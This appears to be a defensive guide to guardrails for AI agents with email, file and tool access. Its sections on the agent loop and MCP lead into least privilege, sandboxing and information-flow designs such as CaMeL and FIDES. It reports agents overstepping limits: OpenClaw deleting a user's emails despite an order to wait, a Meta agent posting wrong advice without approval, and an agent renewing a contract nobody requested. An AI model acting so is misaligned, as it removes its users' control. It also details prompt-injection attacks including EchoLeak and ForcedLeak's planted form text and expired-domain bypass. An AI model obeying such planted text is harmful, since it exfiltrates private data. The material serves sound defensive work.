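# Guardrails and monitoring for AI agents that use email, files and external tools

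## What an agent with email, files and tools can do, and how it goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result, and choosing again until the task is finished. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the chosen actions, so an agent can do more than a chatbot, which only produces text for a person to read. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, document stores and outside services so that they can answer customers, sort paperwork or repair code. Each connection also lets an agent do damage, either because a stranger has planted instructions in something it reads or because it makes a mistake or goes beyond its assigned task. Guardrails and monitoring limit that damage. Guardrails are automatic checks outside the model that can allow, change, hold or block a message or an action. Monitoring is the recording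 and review of what the agent does.

### The agent loop

Suppose an accounts department gets emails all day from suppliers asking when it will pay their invoices. It sets up an assistant to answer them from a shared invoice folder. The assistant has four tools, which are functions that the harness can run: `read_inbox`, `read_file`, `send_email` and `fetch_url`, which opens a web address. Someone has left a confidential spreadsheet in the folder, listing the prices the company has negotiated with each supplier.

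Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The invoice assistant would work in much the same way:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool with the arguments it takes, and the request, here "answer the new supplier emails".
2. The model receives the prompt as tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text, and generates further tokens. These amount either to a final message for the user or to a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments.
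3. If the output is a tool call, say `read_inbox()`, the harness runs it. The model has no access to the mailbox of its own. It produces text, and the harness treats some of that text as a request.
4. The harness appends the result, in this case the full text of the emails, to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
5. The model might now call `read_file` on an invoice and then `send_email(to, body)` with a payment date. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call in it.

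Step 3 matters most to anyone who has to control an agent, because the model's request passes through ordinary software that can block it before it is executed.

The model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, also limits the loop. The prompt grows with every tool result, and an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the conversation passes a set length, the Codex harness replaces it with a shorter version meant to preserve the gist, a process called compaction. This matters for safety because a rule stated only in the conversation may be lost.

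### Tools from elsewhere: the Model Context Protocol

The accounts department could write its four tools itself or get them from other software suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). By July 2026, the project was counting close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

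In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host is the application in which the agent runs, and a server is a program that offers tools, such as one that reads and sends the company's mail. The host opens a separate client, or connector, for each server. In the exchange described in the MCP documentation, the client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of its arguments. The host makes these available to the model. When the model produces a tool call, the host intercepts it, passes it to the right server as a `tools/call` request and adds the result to the conversation. So whoever runs the server writes some of the text that the model receives, both in the tool descriptions and in the results.

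The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how agents connect to tools, but leaves most of the safety to the people who build the host. According to the MCP architecture page, the host enforces security policy and obtains consent, and servers do not see the full conversation. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and it does not prescribe how. This can leave gaps in protection. In Codex, for example, the sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses the agent can access, covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. According to Bolin, tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

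The July 2026 version of the protocol made it easier to check which tool an agent is calling. Each web request now carries the tool's name in a header, so a gateway (a proxy that the agent's traffic passes through) can read it without opening the message. The arguments, including an email's recipient, stay in the message body. A gateway that reads only headers could therefore block `send_email` altogether, but it could not tell a supplier's address from a stranger's.

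### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose one of the emails in the inbox asks the assistant to open the price spreadsheet and send the contents to an address outside the company, instead of asking about an invoice. The harness appends this email to the prompt at step 4 just as it appends the others, and the model generates its next tokens from the whole prompt. It may well generate a call to `read_file` and then a call to `send_email`.

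This is prompt injection, which is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types to the model, and indirect when the instructions arrive in an email, a file, a web page or a tool result. The indirect form is more serious for the invoice assistant because anyone who writes to the accounts department can put text into the prompt, without an account or any access to the system.

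A model may follow orders that come from a supplier even though the items in its prompt are labelled. In Codex, every item in the initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), and tool results come in as items of their own type. But these labels are only hints about how much weight to give each item, and nothing inside the model enforces them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, compares the problem with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the input separate from the command, so the database engine can never interpret the input as an instruction. A language model has no such separation to enforce,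 because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Developers can train a model to rank instructions above data, or mark the data as data, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish between the two. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

That argument is based on how the models work, not on measurements of how often attacks succeed. A newer model that falls for fewer attacks reduces the risk but still lacks the boundary.

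Security engineers know the resulting situation as the confused deputy: a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority steers into misusing it. The attacker cannot open the shared folder. The assistant can, and the assistant may also send mail. A check on whether the assistant's account has permission to read the file will pass, and so will a check on whether it has permission to send an email, though the two together amount to a theft. Engineers can repair a conventional confused deputy. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct use of every tool that the model can call. For the invoice assistant that assumption looks like this:

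| Tool | What the assistant needs it for | What an attacker could get from it |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Reading supplier queries | A way into the prompt, and other suppliers' mail |
| `read_file` | Looking up an invoice | Any file in the folder, including the price spreadsheet |
| `send_email` | Replying to the supplier | Delivery of stolen text to any address |
| `fetch_url` | Opening a link to an invoice | Hostile text from a web page, and a second way out, since a web address can itself carry data |

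### Three causes of harm

*An agent can follow an attacker's instructions.* The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) reports that the flaw was found by Aim Labs, the research arm of the security firm Aim Security. An outsider only had to send an employee an email, which the employee did not need to open. When the employee later asked Copilot about a subject mentioned in the email, Copilot retrieved the email along with company documents, followed the instructions in the email, and produced an answer that caused the employee's software to send data to the attacker's server. The attacker could steal anything in Copilot's context: the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the user's mailbox, files, internal sites and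 Teams messages.

Microsoft's defences included a classifier meant to catch injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a restriction on the sites from which the browser would load content. The attack got past all three. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates Microsoft's repair to May and the public disclosure, under the identifier CVE-2025-32711, to 11 June. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

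EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, not a theft, and its novelty is open to some dispute. Reddy and Gujral present it as the first known case of a prompt injection that could extract real data from a production system. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes often on the subject, saw it as an extended version of an attack already known from a dozen products, which required the victim to click a link. He thinks the important point is the combination of three things in one system: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and some channel to the outside. The invoice assistant has all three. Copilot could not send an email by itself, but displaying an answer was enough to provide the channel. After the EchoLeak repair, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* recorded another command-injection flaw in the same product. It let an outsider obtain information over a network,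 and Microsoft has also fixed it on its side.

An agent can cause harm through its own mistake. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, connected an autonomous agent, OpenClaw, to her main inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on the real one it started deleting emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on.

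Yue was not certain of the cause, but her explanation in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* is that the larger inbox filled the context window and triggered compaction. If that is right, the order to wait was most likely lost when the conversation was shortened. That order, a sentence in the prompt, was the only safeguard on the inbox. Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page records an attempt to delete them.

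*An agent can exceed its task.* In March 2026 The Information reported, from internal messages and an incident report, that a Meta engineer had asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent analysed the question, then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong. It led to about two hours in which employees could access company and user data they were not authorised to see, according to *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor. Meta confirmed the incident and told The Information that "no user data was mishandled".

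The Meta case also involved a mistake, since correct advice would have exposed nothing, and Yue's agent also did something its user had not approved. Real incidents will often have both causes. Separating them still helps when choosing controls, because a classifier that looks for malicious text would have found none in Yue's inbox or in the forum question. The invoice assistant could do harm in the same two ways without an attacker. It could make a mistake, such as attaching one supplier's bank details to a reply to another, or take an action nobody approved, such as emailing every supplier with an overdue invoice when someone asked only for a list of those invoices.

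### The kinds of control

The first control is to limit access, because an assistant can't leak the price spreadsheet if it can't open it. Developers can also keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. Once the model has proposed a tool call, a policy engine can check it against written rules, such as one that allows `send_email` to send only to addresses on the supplier list. Detectors, which are classifiers that score text, look for attacks in what the agent reads and for confidential data in what it sends. For the few actions that would be hard to undo, the harness can wait for a person's approval, as long as the wait doesn't depend on the model retaining an instruction. These checks can run in the harness, at a gateway or inside the tool, and their location determines which actions can bypass them. Logs preserve each session's trace, the ordered record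 of what the agent read and which tools it called, so that someone can notice trouble and stop it. Some security firms sell several of these controls together, including F5, which acquired its product by buying CalypsoAI. To test the controls, developers attack the assistant with them switched on and count how often the spreadsheet leaks.

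## Limiting which tools, data and networks the agent can reach

Giving a program only the access its task requires is a principle that security engineers call least privilege. It guards against an agent's own mistakes as well as an attacker's instructions. It matters more for agents than for ordinary software, such as a payroll program, which uses its access only in the ways its developers programmed. An agent chooses its actions as it goes and may use any access it has.

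OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, gives an example that involves no attacker. An invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The payment system may allow the renewal because the vendor and the amount are both within its rules. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

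The designer has to compare the agent's access with its task, as well as with the rules of each system it uses. The designer first lists every tool, account and data store the agent can reach, then removes what the task does not need and splits any remaining broad tools into narrower ones. The next steps are to give the agent its own identity, with credentials that expire, then run it in a sandbox, and finally restrict egress, the sending of data to outside addresses.

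### Listing and removing

The list should name individual functions, because one connection can cover several. OpenAI points out that searching tickets, changing records, sending messages outside and administering a service carry different risks, even when one product offers them all. For each function, the designer notes what it can read, what it can change, where it can send data, whose account it uses and who in the company is responsible for it. The list should also include files and saved passwords on the machine where the agent runs.

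OpenAI also asks for the agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing it can finish before someone else has to decide. For the invoice assistant, that is emailing the negotiated prices to a stranger, which nobody can undo.

Once it has made the list, the accounts department can drop `fetch_url`, because suppliers can attach their invoices and a clerk can open the occasional link. The department can also move the price spreadsheet out of the invoice folder, since the agent never needs it to answer a supplier's query.

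### Which combinations to break

Tools that look harmless on their own can be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the combination behind EchoLeak: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three stops the data theft.

A single MCP server can supply all three parts of the trifecta. Willison's example is GitHub's official server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that could leak the private data. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely. He notes that when researchers report such attacks, software vendors usually block the route by which data could leave. That is often the least disruptive part to remove, since people tend to want an agent to read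 strangers' mail and look up company records.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

The words "change state" make Meta's rule broader than Willison's trifecta, because they cover deleting an email or making a payment as well as sending data out. Meta allows an agent that needs all three properties to have them only if it does not run autonomously. At a minimum, a person or another reliable check must approve what it does.

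Meta works its rule through for an email agent, and the same choices exist for the invoice assistant:

| Property removed | What the assistant would do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Read mail only from trusted senders | A trusted supplier's account may be hijacked |
| Private data | Answer general questions without opening invoices | An attacker could have it send suppliers false bank details |
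| Changing state or communicating externally | Draft replies for a clerk to check and send | The clerk may send a misleading draft |

A useful email agent, including the invoice assistant, often needs all three. Meta acknowledges that some valuable uses will not fit the rule easily, such as background work where stopping for a person would be disruptive or ineffective. The rule does let an agent change configuration partway through a session. For example, an agent could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The harness would have to make that switch, because a model that has read hostile text cannot be trusted to make it.

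The rule also treats each property as either present or absent, but a designer can often limit one without removing it. If the assistant answers one supplier at a time and can open only that supplier's invoices, it still has all three properties, but most of what it could leak is information the supplier already has.

The more serious objection is that an agent with only two of the properties can still do damage. Willison, posting as simonw in *New prompt injection papers*, criticised Meta's diagram for marking the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as "safe". He was right, because the fraud with false bank details in the table would work even if the fraudster never saw an invoice. Agents can also do damage without an attacker, as Summer Yue's did when it started deleting her mail. Meta warns that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive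 privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege.

An attacker's text can also pass between sessions if one session saves a note or file that a later one reads. Two sessions that each satisfy the rule can then complete the theft together.

### Splitting tools, and why mail permissions are too broad

Designers can enforce their decisions in code by giving the assistant narrow tools. The assistant could have `create_draft` instead of `send_email`, which would leave the message for a clerk to send. It could also have `read_invoice(number)`, which opens only invoices, instead of `read_file`.

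The mail and file services behind these tools have permissions of their own, and they rarely divide access so finely. Most use OAuth, a standard by which a user or administrator gives an application a token, a digital pass, without handing over a password. Each token carries scopes, which define the kinds of access it allows. These are the scopes for Gmail that matter most here, from Google's documentation:

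| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `gmail.readonly` | Viewing all messages and settings |
| `gmail.send` | Sending mail |
| `gmail.compose` | Managing drafts and sending mail |
| `gmail.modify` | Reading, composing and sending, but not immediate permanent deletion |

Google offers no Gmail scope that covers only drafts, and none that limits an application to one folder or one correspondent. A drafts-only tool for Gmail must therefore hold a token that can also send. The tool's code enforces the limit by offering the model only `create_draft`. This works only if the token stays inside the tool, because anyone who obtained it could send mail directly.

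According to Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online*, the `Mail.ReadWrite` permission lets an application create, read, update and delete email but not send it. An assistant that only writes drafts therefore doesn't need `Mail.Send`, but `Mail.ReadWrite` also lets it delete email.

For files, the document store's layout may matter as much as the tool. Microsoft's `Sites.Selected` permission limits an application to chosen sites in SharePoint, Microsoft's document system. UiPath, an automation software company, recommends this permission in its setup instructions. If the invoices are stored on a separate site, the permission can prevent the assistant from reaching the price spreadsheet even if `read_invoice` has a bug.

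### Acting as the user or as itself

An agent can use a person's access or have its own. Microsoft describes delegated access as the agent acting on behalf of a user, with rights that the user already has and chooses to delegate. With autonomous access, the agent uses rights granted directly to its own identity.

Delegated access suits an assistant that answers questions for many employees, because each request can reach only what the person making it may see. If the assistant had broad rights of its own, a junior employee could use it to read the directors' files. But an invoice assistant running on a clerk's account could reach whatever the clerk had delegated, perhaps including years of unrelated mail. It might also be hard to tell the assistant's actions from the clerk's in the records, and shutting it off could mean locking out the clerk.

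OpenAI recommends a distinct identity for every agent. This is the better choice for an assistant that works unattended on mail from the public, but a separate identity can still have broad access. Microsoft warns that an application with its own mail permission can, by default, access every mailbox in the organisation. With `Mail.Send`, it can send mail as any user, so an assistant set up this way could write to suppliers as the finance director.

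Administrators can confine the application to chosen mailboxes, but Exchange permissions are cumulative, so the application can still read every mailbox if an older organisation-wide grant remains in place. Microsoft's test command for the narrower grant ignores permissions granted separately in Entra, Microsoft's identity system, so it can report a mailbox as out of scope when the application can open it. Changes can take from 30 minutes to two hours to apply. It is safer to remove the old grant, wait, and then try to open a forbidden mailbox with the application's own credentials.

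It's simpler still to give the assistant a mailbox of its own, which Microsoft's agent platform supports, and ask suppliers to write there.

The identity also needs credentials, but a thief could keep using a stolen permanent password or key long after the task ended. OpenAI instead describes a system that issues a token when a task begins. The token is tied to the agent, the person or system that started the task, and the task's permitted purpose. The harness exchanges it for short-lived credentials, each valid for a particular resource and action. For the invoice assistant, a new email from a supplier could start a task whose credentials open only that supplier's invoices.

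The credentials should never enter the model's context window, since the model can repeat anything in its prompt. A separate program can attach them after the model produces a tool call. Expiry limits how long an attacker can use a stolen credential, but it doesn't stop prompt injection, which can succeed in the few minutes when the assistant is legitimately working.

Separate identities can also share a weak point. In Microsoft's system, a parent record called a blueprint holds the login credentials for the agent identities created under it. Compass Security (2026) points out that an attacker who steals the blueprint's credentials may be able to act as all of them. Common standards are still at an early stage. The US standards institute NIST published a draft concept paper in February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues,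 2026). Its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* project is still taking comments.

### The sandbox and the way out

Removing a tool does little good if the agent can do the same thing another way. An agent without `send_email` can still leak a file if it can run commands, because a one-line command can upload the file. OpenAI warns that command-line access combined with unrestricted outbound network access can bypass higher-level controls.

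A sandbox closes such routes by limiting the agent's environment. The invoice assistant's sandbox would hold the harness and a temporary working folder, with no clerk's documents, no saved passwords and no browser already logged in to company systems. The harness does not provide this isolation automatically. A sandbox around one tool also does not protect the others, as Codex showed, so each MCP server the company runs needs its own limits. A good sandbox can also reduce how many actions need a person's approval.

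Egress control usually blocks all outbound connections except those on an allowlist. The invoice assistant needs to reach the model provider, the mail service and the document store. With everything else blocked, neither an agent following a planted instruction nor malicious software in the sandbox can send the spreadsheet directly to an attacker's server.

Data can still leave by two routes, however. The first is email. The mail service is on the allowlist and delivers to any address, so controlling the recipient requires a rule on the arguments of the tool call. The second, as in EchoLeak, is the display of the agent's answer. When someone reads the answer, their browser may fetch an image whose web address contains stolen data. The sandbox can't block that request because it comes from the reader's computer.

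### ForcedLeak: an allowlist that went out of date

Salesforce had an allowlist for that second route, but it failed because an entry had expired. On 28 July 2025, Noma Security reported a flaw called ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. The flaw received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2025).

The attack began with Web-to-Lead, a public form through which potential customers (leads) send a company their details. An attacker could put instructions in the form's description field. The instructions had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce about the new entry. Willison (2025) reproduced the planted text, which contained questions about how many leads there were, what colour red and yellow make, and what email addresses the leads had. It also contained a request to end the answer with an image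 whose web address included the leads' email addresses. When the employee's browser loaded the image, it sent the email addresses to the server named in that web address.

Salesforce's pages carried a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load content. The list still included `my-salesforce-cms.com`, whose registration had lapsed, so anyone could buy the domain for as little as $5. Noma's researchers bought it, and the customer data appeared in their server logs. In a report quoted by Salesforce Ben, Noma said the theft would have been impossible without this way past the policy.

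The entry was presumably safe when someone added it, but control of the domain later passed to whoever paid for it. A review that checked only for changes to the list would have found nothing wrong. Each entry therefore needs an owner, a reason and a review date, and the review has to confirm who controls the domain now. When a company retires a service, it should delete the entry before letting the domain registration lapse.

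Broad entries need care. The Salesforce policy allowed every address under the expired domain, and PromptArmor, a security vendor, advises against such wildcards. Even an exact entry can be broad if the site has many customers. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses `docs.google.com` as its example of a trusted address, but an attacker can open an account there too.

Salesforce recovered the domain and began allowing only trusted web addresses in its agents' output. This blocked data theft through images and links, but not through email. In April 2026, the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reported that Capsule Security had again found ways to steal data through public forms, in Agentforce and in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. In the Agentforce case, the agent emailed the records out, according to Claw Times, a small site relaying reports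 from CSO Online and VentureBeat. Salesforce said it had fixed the specific case and that its agents' email actions now required human confirmation by default.

### Admitting new tools

Adding or updating a tool can undo these limits. With MCP, a malicious tool description can contain a prompt injection that affects the agent even if it never calls the tool.

Before admitting a server, someone should find out who publishes it, read the tool descriptions and argument lists as the model will receive them, and check what its tools would let the agent do that it can't do already. For example, a calendar tool that can invite outside guests gives the invoice assistant a new way to send text to strangers. The company then pins the version by installing one exact release and refusing automatic updates.

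Changes to a tool after its approval need their own review. OpenAI gives the example of a connector that can only read when a company approves it but can also write after an update. It recommends blocking the new function until its owner has reviewed it. With MCP, the harness can store the approved response to `tools/list` and compare it with each new one. If a tool's description or arguments have changed, the harness can keep that tool disabled until someone has reviewed the change.

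Pinning delays security fixes along with all other updates. It also offers little protection when another company runs the server, because that company can change the code without changing the description. For example, a mail server might begin copying every message to an extra address, and comparing descriptions would show no difference. It can help to scan tools for malicious code, but OpenAI does not regard scanning as a replacement for knowing where a tool comes from or for enforcing limits while it runs.

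### The invoice assistant before and after

Suppose the accounts department had first set up the assistant in a hurry, on a clerk's computer and under the clerk's account. The changes would look like this:

| | Before | After | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | The clerk's whole mailbox | A separate invoice mailbox, one supplier's email per task | Planted instructions in that email |
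| Sending mail | `send_email` to any address | `create_draft`, with a clerk sending | A clerk sends a misleading draft |
| Files | `read_file` on the shared folder, including the price spreadsheet | `read_invoice` on a separate site, for that supplier only | An impostor learns about the supplier's invoices |
| Web | `fetch_url` to any address | Removed | A clerk opens a hostile link by hand |
| Identity | The clerk's account and a permanent key | Its own identity, with credentials that expire after the task | Misuse during the task |
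| Environment | The clerk's computer | A sandbox with a temporary folder | A flaw in the sandbox |
| Network | Any address | The model provider, mail service and document store | Data leaving through those services |

Most of these changes place little burden on the department, but replacing `send_email` with `create_draft` means that a clerk has to handle every reply. If hundreds of queries arrive each day, the clerk may stop reading the drafts closely, or the department may return to the old arrangement. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can lead people to use less governed tools. The department might then let the assistant send email again, but only in reply to the supplier who wrote. The mail permissions described above cannot express that restriction, so separate software would have to check each message's recipient before it is sent.

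## Designing the agent so that untrusted text cannot steer its actions

Suppose the clerks can't keep up with the drafts, and the accounts department gives the assistant `send_email` back. Each supplier's email still goes into the prompt of the model that decides what to send and to whom. A designer can restructure the agent so that a hostile email may still corrupt data, such as an invoice number, but cannot determine the next tool call. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so rewording the attack doesn't get around it. However, the agent can no longer do everything an honest supplier might ask for by email.

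### Two models instead of one

Willison proposed the basic design, the dual LLM (large language model) pattern, in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

Ordinary software passes values between the quarantined model, which reads untrusted text, and the privileged model, which has the tools. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) call this software the orchestrator in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. If the quarantined model finds an invoice number in an email, the orchestrator stores it under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model sees only the name, so it writes `read_invoice($VAR1)`, and the orchestrator fills in the number when it runs the call. An instruction planted in the email may still cause the quarantined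 model to return the wrong number, but the instruction never reaches the privileged model.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list this design as one of six. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
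| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the text, and the planner handles the results by name only | Corrupt the extracted values |
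| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Corrupt the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the step taken before the removal |

In one of their examples, an agent has to collect this month's invoices from a set of files. Under map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether that file is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by submitting a real one.

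The patterns work because they stop an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on today's kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees. This concern matters less for the invoice assistant, which has a narrow job, than for an assistant that employees expect to do anything they ask.

### CaMeL: a program written before the email is opened

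*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, turned the code-then-execute pattern into a system called CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how a planning model writes a Python program that fixes the order of the tool calls, while a quarantined model processes the untrusted data. The interpreter that runs the program attaches a label to every value. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that the interpreter sets these labels, not the model, so an attacker cannot get a better label for a hostile email by manipulating the model.

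Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to answer the newest supplier email with the payment date of the invoice it mentions. From that request alone, the planning model might write this simplified program:

```
email   = read_inbox()[0]
number  = quarantined_model("Which invoice is this about?", email, output="integer")
invoice = read_invoice(number)
date    = quarantined_model("When is payment due?", invoice, output="date")
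send_email(to=email.sender, body=f"We will pay invoice {number} on {date}.")
```

The email comes from a supplier called Acme. In this example, each label records whether a value is trusted and who may read it.

1. `read_inbox` returns the email. The interpreter labels it untrusted and readable by Accounts and Acme.
2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns 1042. The number inherits the email's label, because the email could have influenced it.
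3. `read_invoice(1042)` runs. The department's rules accept an untrusted number here because the call only reads. Accounts and Acme may both read this invoice.
4. The quarantined model extracts the date, which inherits the labels of the invoice and the number.
5. Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter checks whether the recipient may read everything in the body. Acme may, so the reply goes out.

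Suppose the email also contains an instruction to send the price spreadsheet to a stranger. The instruction may affect the quarantined model's output, but that model has no tools and can return only an integer, and the program has no line that opens the spreadsheet.

A cleverer attacker at Acme could get the quarantined model to return 2077, the number of an invoice from another supplier, Birch. The program would then open Birch's invoice and prepare to send its payment date to Acme. A fixed plan alone would not prevent this, but the interpreter blocks the email because the labels allow only Accounts and Birch to read that invoice.

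The labels can miss information revealed by which branch a program takes. For example, a program might set a reply to "no", change it to "yes" if a discount in the price spreadsheet exceeds 10%, and then send the reply. If the discount is smaller, the program skips the change and sends "no" without a secret label, even though the reply reveals that the discount doesn't exceed 10%. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies this flaw in CaMeL's tracking of skipped branches, but notes that most systems of this kind tolerate the leak of a single bit. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives another, formal counterexample, in which labels that track data but not the program's choices fail to prevent a leak. An attacker can't write the program, so they can exploit the flaw only if a user's request leads the planner to write such a branch. Repeated tests at different thresholds could then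 reveal the discount itself.

### FIDES: labels in an ordinary agent loop

CaMeL's planner has to commit to a whole program in advance. Microsoft's FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, where the model chooses one tool call at a time. FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, and the planner can ask a quarantined model about them. The planner can also open a variable and read the full text, but doing so restricts what it can do afterwards (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*).

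Both systems rely on information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s that labels data and checks the labels before the data reach a sensitive operation. FIDES uses two kinds of label:

- Integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Anything derived from both is untrusted.
- Confidentiality can be a set of permitted readers. Only people who may read all the sources may read a result derived from them, so the sets intersect.

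If Accounts and Acme may read one document, and Accounts and Purchasing may read another, only Accounts may read a summary of both.

For tools that send data out, Kolluri and colleagues allow a call if either its integrity or its readers are acceptable. For the invoice assistant, the rule would be:

> allow `send_email(R, d)` if and only if I = T or R ⊆ C(d)

Here R is the set of recipients, d is the message, and C(d) is the set of people allowed to read it. I is the integrity of whatever led the model to make the call and choose the recipients.

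A reply to Acme is an example of a safe call. The planner has opened Acme's email, so I = U and the integrity condition fails. The reply draws on that email and on Acme's invoice, so C(d) = {Accounts, Acme}. The recipient is Acme, and {Acme} ⊆ {Accounts, Acme}, so the policy engine allows the email.

In an unsafe call, planted text has led the planner to open the price spreadsheet, which only Accounts and Purchasing may read. I is still U. The message draws on Acme's email and the spreadsheet, so C(d) = {Accounts, Acme} ∩ {Accounts, Purchasing} = {Accounts}. The recipient is a stranger, so {Stranger} ⊆ {Accounts} is false. Both conditions fail, so the engine blocks the call or asks a person.

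The "or" lets people release information on purpose. If a clerk asks the assistant to send the price list to an auditor, and the assistant has read nothing untrusted, the call goes through even though the auditor is not on the list of readers.

The same check can catch leaks that involve no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an assistant that answers a user's unread mail. Priya has sent the user, Alex, a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco has written to ask about them. A reply based on both emails may go only to people allowed to read both, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the assistant can't send it to Marco without asking Alex first.

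### What the protection costs

Many of the published results come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with email and files, banking, travel booking and Slack messaging. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains how it works. Each test pairs an ordinary task, such as summarising unread emails and forwarding the summary, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The attack text is placed where a stranger's text would normally appear, for example in the body of an email. After the agent finishes, ordinary code rather than a language model checks the outcome, such as whether the email was sent or the money was moved.

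*AgentDojo* (2024) began with 97 tasks and 629 security cases, and recent papers use more than 900 cases. *AgentDojo* acknowledges that its attacks were relatively simple, so a low attack success rate on this benchmark doesn't show how well a system would resist a determined attacker.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure on AgentDojo than tool filtering and two prompt-based defences, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues put the drop from defences such as CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%.

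*The Same Zero* (2026) compares several defences in one setting, including a tool filter, which switches off every tool that the model doesn't select at the start. *SPA* (2026) presents a system that plans first and then checks labels, and reports results with the checks on and off. The FIDES figure below, from tests with OpenAI's o3-mini model, counts only tasks that the agent finished without asking for approval.

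| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence (*The Same Zero*) | 86.6% | 4.3% |
| Tool filter (*The Same Zero*) | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| SPA, label checks off (*SPA*) | 53.0% | At most 0.4% |
| SPA, label checks on (*SPA*) | 29.0% | 0% |
| FIDES (Kolluri and colleagues) | 50.1% | None, by design |

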